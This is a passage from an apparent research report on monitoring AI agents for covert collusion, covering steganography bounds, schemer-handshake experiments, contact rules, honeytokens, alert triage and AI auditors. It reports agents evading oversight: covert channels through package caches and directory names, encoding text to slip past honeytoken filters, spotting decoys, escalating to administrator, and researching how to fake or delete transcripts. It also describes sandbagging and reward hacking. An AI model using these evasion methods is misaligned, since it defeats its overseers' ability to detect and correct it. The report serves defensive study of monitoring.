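The sum covers every possible message x. A hiding method is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε. If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical, and a monitor that only reads the messages can do no better than guess.

Ghanem applies this definition to agents. For a monitor with false-positive rate F, it gives

recall ≤ F + √(ε/2)

With ε = 0.005, the square root is 0.05, so a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of the guilty cases. This limit holds for any detector limited to the same observations. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the messages, its maximum advantage over guessing falls by half.

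Less divergence usually means fewer hidden bits. Suppose innocent agents use phrase A in 90% of messages and an equivalent phrase B in 10%. A sender that encodes random bits in its choice of phrase will use each one half the time. If only one message in ten carries a bit and the rest follow the usual pattern, B appears in 14% of messages.

| Hidden bits per message | Share of messages with B | Divergence | Highest possible recall from one message, at 1% false positives |
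|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.37 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 0.007 | 7% |

Sending a tenth as much per message reduces the divergence about fiftyfold, but the evidence accumulates. Over 100 independent messages, the slower sender passes on 10 bits, the divergence adds up to 0.73, and the ceiling on recall rises to 61%. A monitor that starts afresh with every session loses the evidence from earlier sessions, so Ghanem suggests linking each agent's records across sessions.

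*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes more sophisticated schemes, which are perfectly secure in theory if the sender and recipient share a secret key. In the example, such a scheme could keep B at exactly 10% and still send up to 0.47 bits per message, the natural unpredictability of the choice between A and B. No reader could detect this channel, but the operator could reduce its capacity to zero with a strict format that allows only one of the phrases.

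Nobody has yet established these limits for real agents. Ghanem proposes a detector and a set of experiments, but labels all the numbers in the results tables as illustrative placeholders, so they provide no evidence that the detector works. The formula does not depend on these numbers, but it applies only to monitors that passively observe messages, tool calls and timing, not to an operator that changes the messages or reads its agents' reasoning.

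### What convinces a partner and what convinces a monitor

Agents that want to collude may first have to find out which others are willing. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors would notice such a search. In each trial, three, five or seven agents discussed a payment-software project on a shared channel for up to 15 rounds. Two were "schemers" with instructions to identify each other, but neither knew who the other was or whether there was one. The rest had instructions to do their work and flag anything suspicious. Each schemer could privately name one suspected partner, and a "handshake" succeeded if the two named each other.

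Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 45 of 90 trials without advice on how to signal, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. Agents running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 never succeeded without advice. The successful pairs recognised each other through remarks that also made sense as part of the project, and their ordinary colleagues never flagged them.

Three models then served as monitors, each in three arrangements: reading one message at a time, reading messages while keeping notes, and reading the full transcript afterwards. With thresholds that flagged 5% of ordinary agents, the nine monitors caught 17% to 45% of the 45 unguided handshakes. A handshake counted as caught if the monitor flagged either schemer, so a monitor that flagged 5% of agents at random would have caught almost 10%. The weakest monitor was therefore not much better than chance. With so few handshakes,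 each monitor's catch rate is uncertain by 10 to 15 points.

Accepting a higher false-positive rate would not solve the problem. The monitors' AUROCs were 0.52 to 0.70, so many innocent agents looked as suspicious as the schemers. If errors were independent, even a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false alert in about 30% of discussions among seven innocent agents. Telling the monitors how the schemers usually operated helped somewhat, raising the range to 27% to 54%.

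Monitors usually caught agents more often when the agents had received advice on signalling. The Gemini monitor that read full transcripts caught 82% of the handshakes between advised Gemini agents but only 22% of those between agents without advice. As with the activation probes, a test based on explicit instructions can make a monitor look better than it is.

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a partner will cooperate on less evidence than a monitor needs to act. A message that provides enough evidence for the partner but not for the monitor starts the collusion without triggering a response.

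They examined this gap in a game where two players, each with 40 points, decide whether to take points from a third. If both join in, each ends with 80, but a player who tries alone ends with 30. One sends the other a message, and a monitor that reads it can deduct up to 35 points from the sender. The recipient gains on average by joining if the chance p that the sender will join is above 20%, because then 80p + 30(1 − p) > 40. A monitor that deducted points on the same evidence could be wrong nearly four times out of five.

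With the monitor present, recipients joined the collusion in 90% to 100% of trials after one vague message, compared with 40% to 56% when there was no message. The monitors identified vague messages as attempts to collude in 81% to 99% of their explanations, but punished them less than open proposals. When they held back, they mentioned that the sender could deny the meaning.

The monitors in this game lost nothing by punishing an innocent sender, so some of their leniency may reflect the models' default behavior. An operator could instruct its monitor to respond to weak evidence with a mild measure, such as logging the agent's later messages in more detail. The gap also did not appear in every case. When GPT-5.1 agents played repeatedly and sent vaguer messages, they lost about as much from reduced cooperation as they saved in punishment. The more basic problem in the handshake trials was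 that the monitors often could not tell the schemers from their colleagues.

### Large projects and small agreements

Agents can complete a handshake with very little information, but they need much more for a large joint project. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing let through at most 3 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, agents would need about 27 megabytes of ordinary text, or more than four million words, to pass on a 10-kilobyte file. They would also have to act on what they learned, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face leaves traces in other systems, whatever the messages look like.

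The theoretical limits are a poor reason to stop inspecting messages, because the agents in the 2026 incidents wrote mostly in the open and the next group may well do the same.

The limits of inspecting messages matter more for agreements that require little information. Ghanem's planned experiments involve only one to three bits per round, enough to settle which bidder should win an auction. Every bid could look reasonable, and the harm would appear only in the prices. Agents may also learn to hide their signals. Ghanem cites work by Mathew and colleagues in which badly specified rewards led to hidden signalling that survived paraphrasing. Penalising agents in training for messages the monitor flags might teach them to hide their coordination instead of stopping it, so it would be safer to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training.

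*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* recommends limiting the harm that undetected coordination can do, and looking for the effects of coordination as well as inspecting messages. An auction operator could compare prices with those in test runs where the bidders cannot communicate. An operator of coding agents could issue each agent credentials that only that agent can use, so that sharing them, even in a perfectly hidden message, would not give another agent access.

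## Permitted channels and tripwires

Inspecting messages is hard because the monitor has to work out what the agents meant. An operator can avoid much of this guesswork by deciding in advance which agents may contact each other and by what route, and raising an alert on any other contact. The operator can also plant decoys where no agent has a reason to go.

### Rules about who may contact whom

Contact rules are a form of specification detection, which Calvin Ko and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, developed in the 1990s for Unix programs that run with special privileges. Their project page, *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, explains that these programs had many subtle vulnerabilities and that existing misuse detectors could only catch attacks on known ones. The Davis group instead wrote down what each program was supposed to do and compared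 its audit trail with that description. For example, a program for changing passwords has to write to the password file but has no reason to open a command line, so if it opens one, something is wrong, whichever flaw the attacker used.

Network segmentation enforces similar rules between machines. An administrator divides the network into zones and sets up firewalls that allow only listed connections, such as those from the web servers to one database. An operator of agents could treat each task as a zone. Agents on the same project might share a message channel and a directory, while agents on separate test questions would have no way to communicate with each other.

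Where agents are supposed to be isolated, any message between them breaks the rule, regardless of content. Any of the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's second message board would have justified an alert. In the earlier example of a million conversations a day, a classifier needed a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million for half its alerts to be true. A contact rule can plausibly reach that level because it only checks whether the log shows one agent reading what another wrote, which requires no estimation.

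An alert of this kind shows the operator that the barrier between two tasks has a hole, even if the agents meant no harm. An agent may, for example, have left a note only for itself. Innocent alerts are also easier to deal with than a classifier's errors, which may be scattered over thousands of unrelated conversations. Innocent breaches of a contact rule often come from one cause, such as a badly written script, and stop when someone fixes it.

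Operators can reduce breaches by telling agents the rules. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this rate by up to 96%.

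### Rules for a package service

Suppose that agents need a package service like OpenAI's Artifactory to install software but have no reason to store anything there. The operator gives each run its own credential and writes five rules:

| Rule | Events that raise an alert | A legitimate event that would also raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may only list and download packages | An agent uploads a file, creates a directory, or renames or deletes something | A build script publishes its result by default |
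| Only the release account may add packages | Any other account adds one | An engineer replaces a broken package by hand |
| Each credential is valid for one run | Two runs use the same credential | A run crashes and restarts under a new number |
| Agents may not create accounts or request access tokens | An agent makes any such request | An installer renews its login automatically |
| The service may fetch only from listed package sites | The service contacts any other address | A package site moves its files to a new address |

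In OpenAI's case, rules like these could have raised alerts early. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April, 22 days before the first message-board post. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet by getting Artifactory to fetch outside addresses for them, which would have broken the fifth rule. On 26 June, they exploited a flaw in token renewal to become administrators, which would have broken the fourth.

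The first rule lists what agents may do and forbids everything else, because a list of forbidden actions would be easier to get around. After the July outage, OpenAI restricted the types of request agents could send to Artifactory, but agents could still create directories, and they wrote their messages in the directory names. A rule that allows only listing and downloading would have caught the first such message on 8 July, which a ban on uploading files would have missed.

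The service can refuse a forbidden request as well as report it. Refusing stops the message but may also break legitimate work, so the operator might begin with alerts alone. If agents make 10,000 runs a day and 3% of those runs use a script that tries to publish its result, the operator will get 300 false alarms on the first day. Switching off that step in the script would prevent them. Exempting uploads that look like build results would be riskier, because agents could then store notes under similar file names.

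### Why it is costly to close every channel

Agents can communicate through the package service even if they obey the first rule. Many such services keep a copy of a package after the first request to speed up later downloads. One agent can pass one bit to another by choosing whether to request an obscure package. The second agent then times its own download to find out whether someone has already requested it. OpenAI describes a simpler method, in which an agent writes its message into a web address and a shared index page stores that address for other agents to read.

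Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, explained why such channels are hard to eliminate. Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program passes nothing to its owner. The program could leak the data in several ways:

- Through storage, by leaving it in a file that the owner reads later. Even a file that the program may only read can serve, if the system stops anyone from writing to a file while someone else is reading it. The program opens the file to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0, and the owner checks by trying to write.
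- Through a legitimate output, such as the bill for the program's services, by encoding data in the amount.
- Through what Lampson called covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. The program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and another program can measure how much it slows down.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson called this "quite impractical". Even reading a disk or sharing a processor involves the operating system, and other programs can observe the effects. He proposed instead that a confined program could call only programs that were also confined or were trusted not to leak. For agents, this means that each shared service must either serve only agents that are allowed to communicate with each other or reliably keep the others apart, and Artifactory did neither.

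A trusted service has to block every channel, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Blocking the known ones can also take extra time or computing resources. The service could hide which packages it has already copied by delaying every download to match the slowest, or the operator could run a separate copy of the service for each agent. The operator could hide changes in load by giving each agent its own machine or adding artificial work. Operators share services and machines largely to save this time and these resources.

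Lampson also mentioned the less demanding option of accepting some leakage but limiting its rate. Suppose the package service allows each run 500 requests, and each download reveals only whether someone has requested that package before. An agent can then receive at most 500 bits this way, or about 60 characters. That limit would hamper a large joint project but not a small agreement such as rigging an auction, so an auction operator might need stricter isolation.

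OpenAI has since moved closer to full isolation. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes the company's offline environments for training and testing its frontier models. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries of these environments, and their findings included communication across isolated tasks.

Firewall rules may also allow more than the operator intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which the firewall let an agent contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The firewall allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address allows access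 to every function available there, and it now blocks requests that do not carry the session's own token. Two isolated agents could exchange files in the same way if both could reach a storage service and log in to the same account.

### Keeping the rules current

Contact rules go out of date as a deployment changes. False alarms soon make it obvious when a rule has become too strict, but there is no sign that a rule has become too loose until agents find the gap. A gap can open when someone adds a shared cache or forgets to remove a temporary exemption. OpenAI writes that such gaps often result from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

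An operator can look for gaps by trying to break its own rules. OpenAI's August 2026 plan includes automated probers that regularly test whether its controls still work. For the package service, a prober could use an agent's credential to try every hour to create a directory. If the request succeeds or no alert arrives, the rule has stopped working. This only tests channels that someone has thought of, so OpenAI is also working towards having AI agents continuously search for new ones. Temporary exemptions could expire after a few days.

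Some agents have to work together, and contact rules do not cover what they write on a permitted channel. An ordinary message there can carry hidden content. The rules can still reduce how much content needs checking. If 10,000 agents work in teams of five, there are 20,000 permitted pairs out of almost 50 million possible pairs. The operator can use its more expensive content monitors on the permitted pairs and rely on contact rules for the rest.

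Isolation also has a drawback: security software on the host cannot monitor activity inside a virtual machine. Anthropic runs code for one of its products in such a machine and lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Decoy credentials, files and services

A tripwire is a decoy with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. It might be a fake password, a file that no task requires, or a server that does no real work. Security staff call decoy data a honeytoken and a decoy machine a honeypot. They monitor the service a fake password appears to unlock, and an attempt to log in with the fake password raises an alert. A tripwire can catch agents that arrived by a route nobody had listed, as long as they touch the decoy.

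Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes a version that can stop an agent before it uses the decoy. The operator places random strings where the agent should not look, such as in directories outside its sandbox or in the names of servers it should never reach. When an agent reads a file, its software normally includes the contents in the next request to the model. A filter blocks any request that contains one of the strings.

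Accidental matches are very unlikely. There are about 218 trillion possible strings of eight letters and digits, counting capitals separately. If agents sent a trillion characters of random text a day, any given string would appear by chance about once every seven months, and a longer string would appear even less often. False alarms are much more likely to come from innocent agents that open the wrong directory by mistake.

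Anthropic tested the method by replaying 1,753 sessions from Siren, the same set of weakened sandboxes. The model had escaped in 1,294 of them, and the filter would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those, or 93%. The true share of escapes caught might be lower, because Siren recorded an escape only when the model set off a tripwire outside the sandbox, so the count omits escapes that avoided every tripwire. The researchers had also built the weaknesses and knew where an escaping agent was likely to go, which an operator would have to guess.

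An agent can get around the filter by encoding what it reads. Anthropic warns that a model may try this if the subagents it launches keep failing. By default, Anthropic's tool therefore puts the honeytoken in the subagent's error message, which blocks the main agent too if it passes the error on to its model. The filter also lets anyone who learns a honeytoken halt an organisation's agents by inserting it into their prompts, and the agents stay blocked until staff replace the string. Colluding agents could do this by accident. If one posted a stolen honeytoken to a message board, the filter would block every agent that read the post, and the blocks would give the operator a list of readers.

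### How AI agents respond to decoys

Agents may ignore a decoy if they have an easier way to reach their goal. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had an AI agent try to steal records from a mock service. The service had decoys, including a backup file with a fake key, but a debugging page also leaked the real key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

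Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the leak had been, and ran 20 sessions with each of three versions of the debugging page:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Closed | 0 | 0 |
| Returns a fake key | 0 | 19 |

Closing the leak was enough to prevent the theft. The fake key added no measurable protection, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. That rate is probably higher than an operator should expect, because the instructions told the agent which pages to look at. The experiments used small models (4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters), and larger ones may behave differently.

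In a later trial, an innocent agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page anyway, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost its access. Traditional decoys rely on legitimate users never touching them, which is a weaker assumption for agents that explore their surroundings and try whatever looks useful. Ghifiardi recommends treating contact with a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure. In these experiments, the service blocked the agent for 15 minutes.

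Capable agents may also recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a hacking agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues to look for, compared with 19% without them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes a search that found more than 21,000 open-source honeypots on the internet. These results are for decoy machines, which must imitate a working system and often get details such as timing wrong. A fake password gives an agent much less to examine, and trying it raises the alert. With Anthropic's filter, just reading it is usually enough to raise the alert. An agent that suspects every password it finds may also leave the real ones alone, which would benefit the operator.

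A group can avoid decoys more easily than a single agent, because one member can test a suspected decoy and warn the others. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents on OpenAI's second board risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. The operator can respond by giving each run different decoys, which would also help detect covert coordination directly. If agent 7 tries a password that the operator planted only where agent 3 could find it, the password must have passed between them somehow, even if no sensor recorded the channel.

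Decoys could do harm during training. If an operator plants a fake note from another agent and raises an alert on any reply, agents that reply and go on to earn a reward could learn to use improvised channels. OpenAI's agents picked up that habit partly from finding real notes. Fake passwords seem safer in training, provided that using one never helps an agent complete its task.

OpenAI announced "deception-based tripwires" for its research systems in its August 2026 plan but did not describe the decoys. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, Anthropic uses honeypots in its security programme and Google DeepMind has proposed them for detecting misaligned agents. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in presenting them as widely accepted.

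## Handling alerts without exhausting the reviewers

Contact rules and tripwires can raise fewer false alarms than classifiers, but someone still has to look at each alert and decide what to do. In many large organisations this is the job of a security operations centre (SOC), a team of analysts who receive alerts from many tools. SOC analysts often get more alerts than they can investigate, and people who monitor agents are likely to have the same problem.

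### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to check alerts less carefully as false alarms accumulate. An analyst who has seen the same alert prove false a hundred times may close the next one after a glance, leave it in the queue or switch off the rule that triggers it. An engineer can measure a detector's false-positive rate on recorded data without involving reviewers, but fatigue depends on the reviewers themselves, particularly on how many alerts they get, how many of those are true and how much time they have.

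A detector that catches more attacks can leave an organisation stopping fewer of them, if it raises so many alerts that analysts follow up a smaller share. Suppose a detector catches 60% of attacks with 100 alerts a day, and analysts follow up 90% of the true alerts. The organisation stops 54% of attacks. Engineers then lower the threshold, so the detector catches 80% of attacks but raises 1,000 alerts a day. If analysts now follow up only half of the true alerts, the organisation stops 40% of attacks.

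Real alert volumes can be much higher than this. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years, or about 79,000 a day. The alerts came from Zeek at a supercomputing centre in Illinois with more than 17,000 users. In a conference presentation of the study, Yang (2024) cites 227 reports of true attacks at the centre over about twenty years, an average of 11 a year. Even if every attack set off thousands of alerts, almost all the alerts would have had other causes.

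### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most IDSs overwhelming. Those who reported more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in teams of fewer than 20 analysts. That is over 5,000 alerts per analyst, or one every six seconds of an eight-hour shift, although software merges many of these alerts before anyone sees them.

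One lead analyst said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Interviewees used the term for false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, but also for benign triggers. A benign trigger occurs when a rule matches what it was written to match, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, one rule correctly detected outdated versions of Java, which many companies kept using.

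Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% are mostly benign triggers. They base this on what analysts told them, not on a count of alarms, and they recruited participants through senior managers they could reach. But the distinction between benign triggers and false positives may help explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not see false positives as a significant problem.

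The two kinds of alarm need different remedies. A more precise rule can prevent false alarms. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Benign triggers are harder to prevent, because the analyst has to know what else is going on in the organisation. Another SOC spent time on a flood of unusual diagnostic traffic that the network team could not explain. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC. Operators of agents often start new test runs and change models, so their reviewers will need an up-to-date schedule of both.

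The port-sweep alert at OpenAI on 27 June looked like a benign trigger because a hacking test explained the sweep, but the test did not explain the message board. A form for closing alerts about agents could therefore have reviewers record separately whether the event happened and who authorised it.

Written reasons matter because analysts are often right without being able to say why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own SOC. They judged 83% of the cases correctly but seldom gave a correct justification. The figure is rough given the small sample, but an investigator who later finds an alert marked "harmless" can still learn little from the label alone.

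### An alarm that nobody acted on

In 2013, attackers put malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. Months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detection tool. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, the tool detected the malware, and Target's security operations center in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to the center in Minneapolis, which took no action.

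The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most SOCs avoid automatic responses because false alarms are so frequent that such responses would disrupt the business. They suggest that frequent false alarms may also have made the Minneapolis team sceptical of this one. That would be alert fatigue, but it is only a guess about what the team was thinking. A more sensitive detector would not have helped, whether or not the guess is right.

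### Turning many alerts into a few

Researchers have tried to reduce the number of alerts that reach a person without discarding the true ones, for example by finding the causes that keep producing alerts. Klaus Julisch (2003), in *Clustering Intrusion Detection Alarms to Support Root Cause Analysis*, found that a few dozen persistent causes generally account for over 90% of an IDS's alerts. Julisch's software groups alerts that become identical once it replaces details with broader categories, such as a specific address with "a web server" or a specific time with "a weekday". An analyst then works out what is causing each large group and either fixes the cause or filters out its alerts.

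With this method, the reviewer in the earlier example would see one group instead of the 300 false alarms that the build script sets off in a day. The reduction lasts only until new causes appear, so someone has to repeat the analysis regularly.

Valdes and Skinner (2001), in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, combined alerts that probably belong to the same incident, even if they come from different sensors and do not match exactly. Their software compares two alerts feature by feature, gives each feature a similarity between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average:

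similarity = Σ (weight × feature similarity) / Σ weight

The weights reflect how closely the analyst expects each feature to match. If the average exceeds a threshold, the software merges the alerts. The analyst can also set a minimum for a feature, so alerts that differ too much on it never merge.

In the earlier example of twelve agents, agent 3 wrote a file called tmp7 at 14:03 and agent 6 read it at 14:05. Suppose both events raise alerts. The file is the same (similarity 1), the times are close (0.9) and the agents are different (0). With weights of 1 for the file and 0.5 each for time and agent, the weighted average is (1 + 0.45 + 0) / 2, or about 0.73. At a threshold of 0.7 the alerts merge, and the later reads by agents 7 and 11 can join them, so the reviewer gets one incident instead of four alerts. If the agent had a weight of 1, the average would be 0.58 and the alerts would stay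 separate. To find groups of agents, an operator has to give a shared file more weight than a shared agent. The operator also has to exclude files that every agent uses, such as the style guide, because they would merge unrelated alerts into one incident.

*NoDoze* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) ranks alerts by the events that led up to them. A program that opens a command line may raise an alert whether a maintenance script or an e-mail attachment started it, but only the second case is alarming. NoDoze traces these events as a graph of causes and effects and scores each link by how rarely similar events have happened in the organisation. It then spreads the scores along neighbouring links and combines them into one score for the alert. In a test on 364 alerts at a corporate research laboratory, it consistently ranked true alerts above false ones. Discarding alerts below a cutoff removed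 84% of the false alarms, which would have saved analysts more than 90 hours a week.

Causal history seems especially useful for agents. Many agents edit the tests that grade their work, but few do so just after reading a file from an agent on a separate task. The operator needs the event identifiers described earlier to link those two steps automatically. However, the method treats frequent events as harmless. If it updated its history every day, it would soon have treated the traffic on OpenAI's second message board as normal, so an operator should calculate the frequencies from a period that someone has already checked.

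### OpenAI's monitoring programme

OpenAI has published the most informative figures on how many alerts an agent monitor raises in regular use. In March 2026 it described a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4, according to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. IT Brief UK reports that it examined tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task) in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity.

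That is about 46 moderate alerts a week, which a small team can read carefully. If the monitor examined at least 20 million trajectories and each alert concerned one of them, it flagged at most 1 in 20,000. Even if every alert was false, the monitor's false-positive rate would be far lower than the rates measured in tests of the probes discussed earlier.

Estimating how much the monitor missed is much harder. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported separately, but employees notice only some misconduct, and probably the more obvious cases. Reading a random sample of unflagged trajectories would not settle the question either. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing, the 3/n rule would put the rate of missed misconduct below 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to 20,000 missed cases among 20 million trajectories. Staged misconduct gives a better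 estimate of recall, but only for the kinds the testers thought of.

The March figures also cover only part of what OpenAI's agents do. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring of written reasoning was not running on the July tests because it had concentrated on internal coding rather than research. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reported that monitoring now covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

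The October post lists four automated layers that come before the human response: activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Such layers can keep the human workload small. If three successive layers each forwarded 90% of the guilty runs they received and 5% of the innocent ones, and their mistakes were independent, 125 of every million innocent runs would reach a person. But only 73% of guilty runs would, because every layer loses some. Like repeated alerts on one agent, the layers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so the real number of false alarms would probably be higher.

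### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI changed its rules for responders after the July incident. Under its August plan, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Those staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

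The rule makes stopping the default. The alert of 19 July arrived at 12:03, and the agents read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before they read the secrets. However, that alert came from a cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule in connection with its reasoning monitors.

The cost of the rule depends on how many severe alerts are false and how quickly staff can prove it:

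| False severe alerts a week (assumed) | Share cleared within 30 minutes (assumed) | Unnecessary pauses a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |

One pause a week is a minor nuisance. At ten or more, researchers who keep losing experiments will press for a narrower definition of "severe", and tired responders may start declaring alerts false to keep the work going. Fifty alerts a week is plausible, since the March system raised moderate alerts at close to that rate. Grouping alerts by cause would help a lot. If the 50 alerts came from five causes and staff cleared four in time, only the fifth would still require a pause, though that pause might affect several runs.

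OpenAI says its new monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table best matches them. The March figure of no top-severity alerts in five months is encouraging, but it comes from an earlier system that monitored coding work. Tests of hacking ability probably produce many more events that look alarming.

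Responders also need to know what counts as a false alert. If they may dismiss an alert because its trigger was benign, one like the alert in June could still end with the run continuing. OpenAI is working on a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. With such a list, responders who found a message board would have reason to escalate even after someone had explained the port sweep.

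### AI models as triage analysts

AI models can read far more alerts than people can. In October 2025, METR tested how well models find misconduct in records of agent runs that human reviewers had labelled. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging cases were artificial, because researchers had told a model to underperform and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning.

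OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a figure of about 98% for reward hacking, and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If the 98% is recall and the false-positive rate is 5%, that ratio implies misconduct in about 3% of runs. At the same rates, if misconduct occurred in one run in a thousand, there would be about 51 false alarms for each real catch.

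Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where an operator must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An operator can make such an estimate without knowing which alerts are true. If a share q of runs raises an alert, R is the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

base rate = (q − F) / (R − F)

Suppose the auditor flags 7% of runs. If it catches 98% of runs with misconduct (R) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (F), the estimated base rate of misconduct is 2.2%. If F is really 6%, the estimate falls to 1.1%. An error of one percentage point in F is tolerable when misconduct is common, but it would be far larger than a base rate of 1 in 50,000, so this method could not measure rare covert coordination.

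An AI auditor should do better at triage, where it reads only the cases that another monitor has flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are true. An auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would keep 98 true alerts and 45 false ones, leaving human reviewers with 143 alerts to read, about two thirds of them true. This estimate is probably optimistic, because innocent runs that one monitor has already wrongly flagged are likely to be harder to judge.

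Newer models may also refuse the job. Hall and Thompson could not test Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5 because both declined to label the logs. They suspected a different prompt would have worked but kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. An operator should treat a refusal as an unread alert and send it to another model or a person, because the most alarming logs might otherwise go unread.

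A more serious concern is that a monitor may share weaknesses with the agent it watches. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. Two monitors that each miss 20% of cases independently would together miss only 4%, but two copies of one model may miss the same 20%. A monitor might also excuse conduct it would engage in itself, as some of METR's analysis agents seemed to do when they adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. That does not show that a different company's model would have done better, and Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models are more lenient toward others from the same company.

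Agents may also try to deceive an AI reviewer. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents on the second message board mistakenly believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, and they extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete the transcripts. An operator can make such deception harder by using models from different developers and having people check a sample of the dismissed alerts. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test whether its monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue agent and deserve trust.

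### What an investigation costs

Confirming an alert takes much less work than finding out what a group of agents did. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 in model credits on their analysis, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and, according to Hall and Thompson, had to raise the investigators' limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Outside investigators without this help would have had to find the money and computing capacity themselves.

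The analysis agents were often unreliable, and some misunderstandings took a long time to clear up. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, was a stage of a joint project. They didn't learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit to OpenAI, more than two weeks after the first. The name usually referred to one of the group's main organisers, which sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

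Investigating 46 alerts a week in this depth, at $300 each, would cost about $14,000 a week, which a large AI company can easily afford. Investigating 10,000 alerts a day would cost $3 million a day. In the earlier example, where catching a colluding group prevented $30,000 of harm, an alert would need a better than 1 in 100 chance of being true to justify a $300 investigation, compared with 1 in 1,500 for a $20 one. An operator can start with a $20 check and pay for the full investigation only if the check raises that chance above 1 in 100.

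## Which monitoring architectures hold up as traffic grows

An operator that runs ten times as many agents must record and read far more traffic, even before investigating any alerts. Some of a monitor's workload grows in proportion to the number of agents and some grows much faster, so a design that works for a thousand agents may fail for a hundred thousand.

### How fast agent traffic is growing

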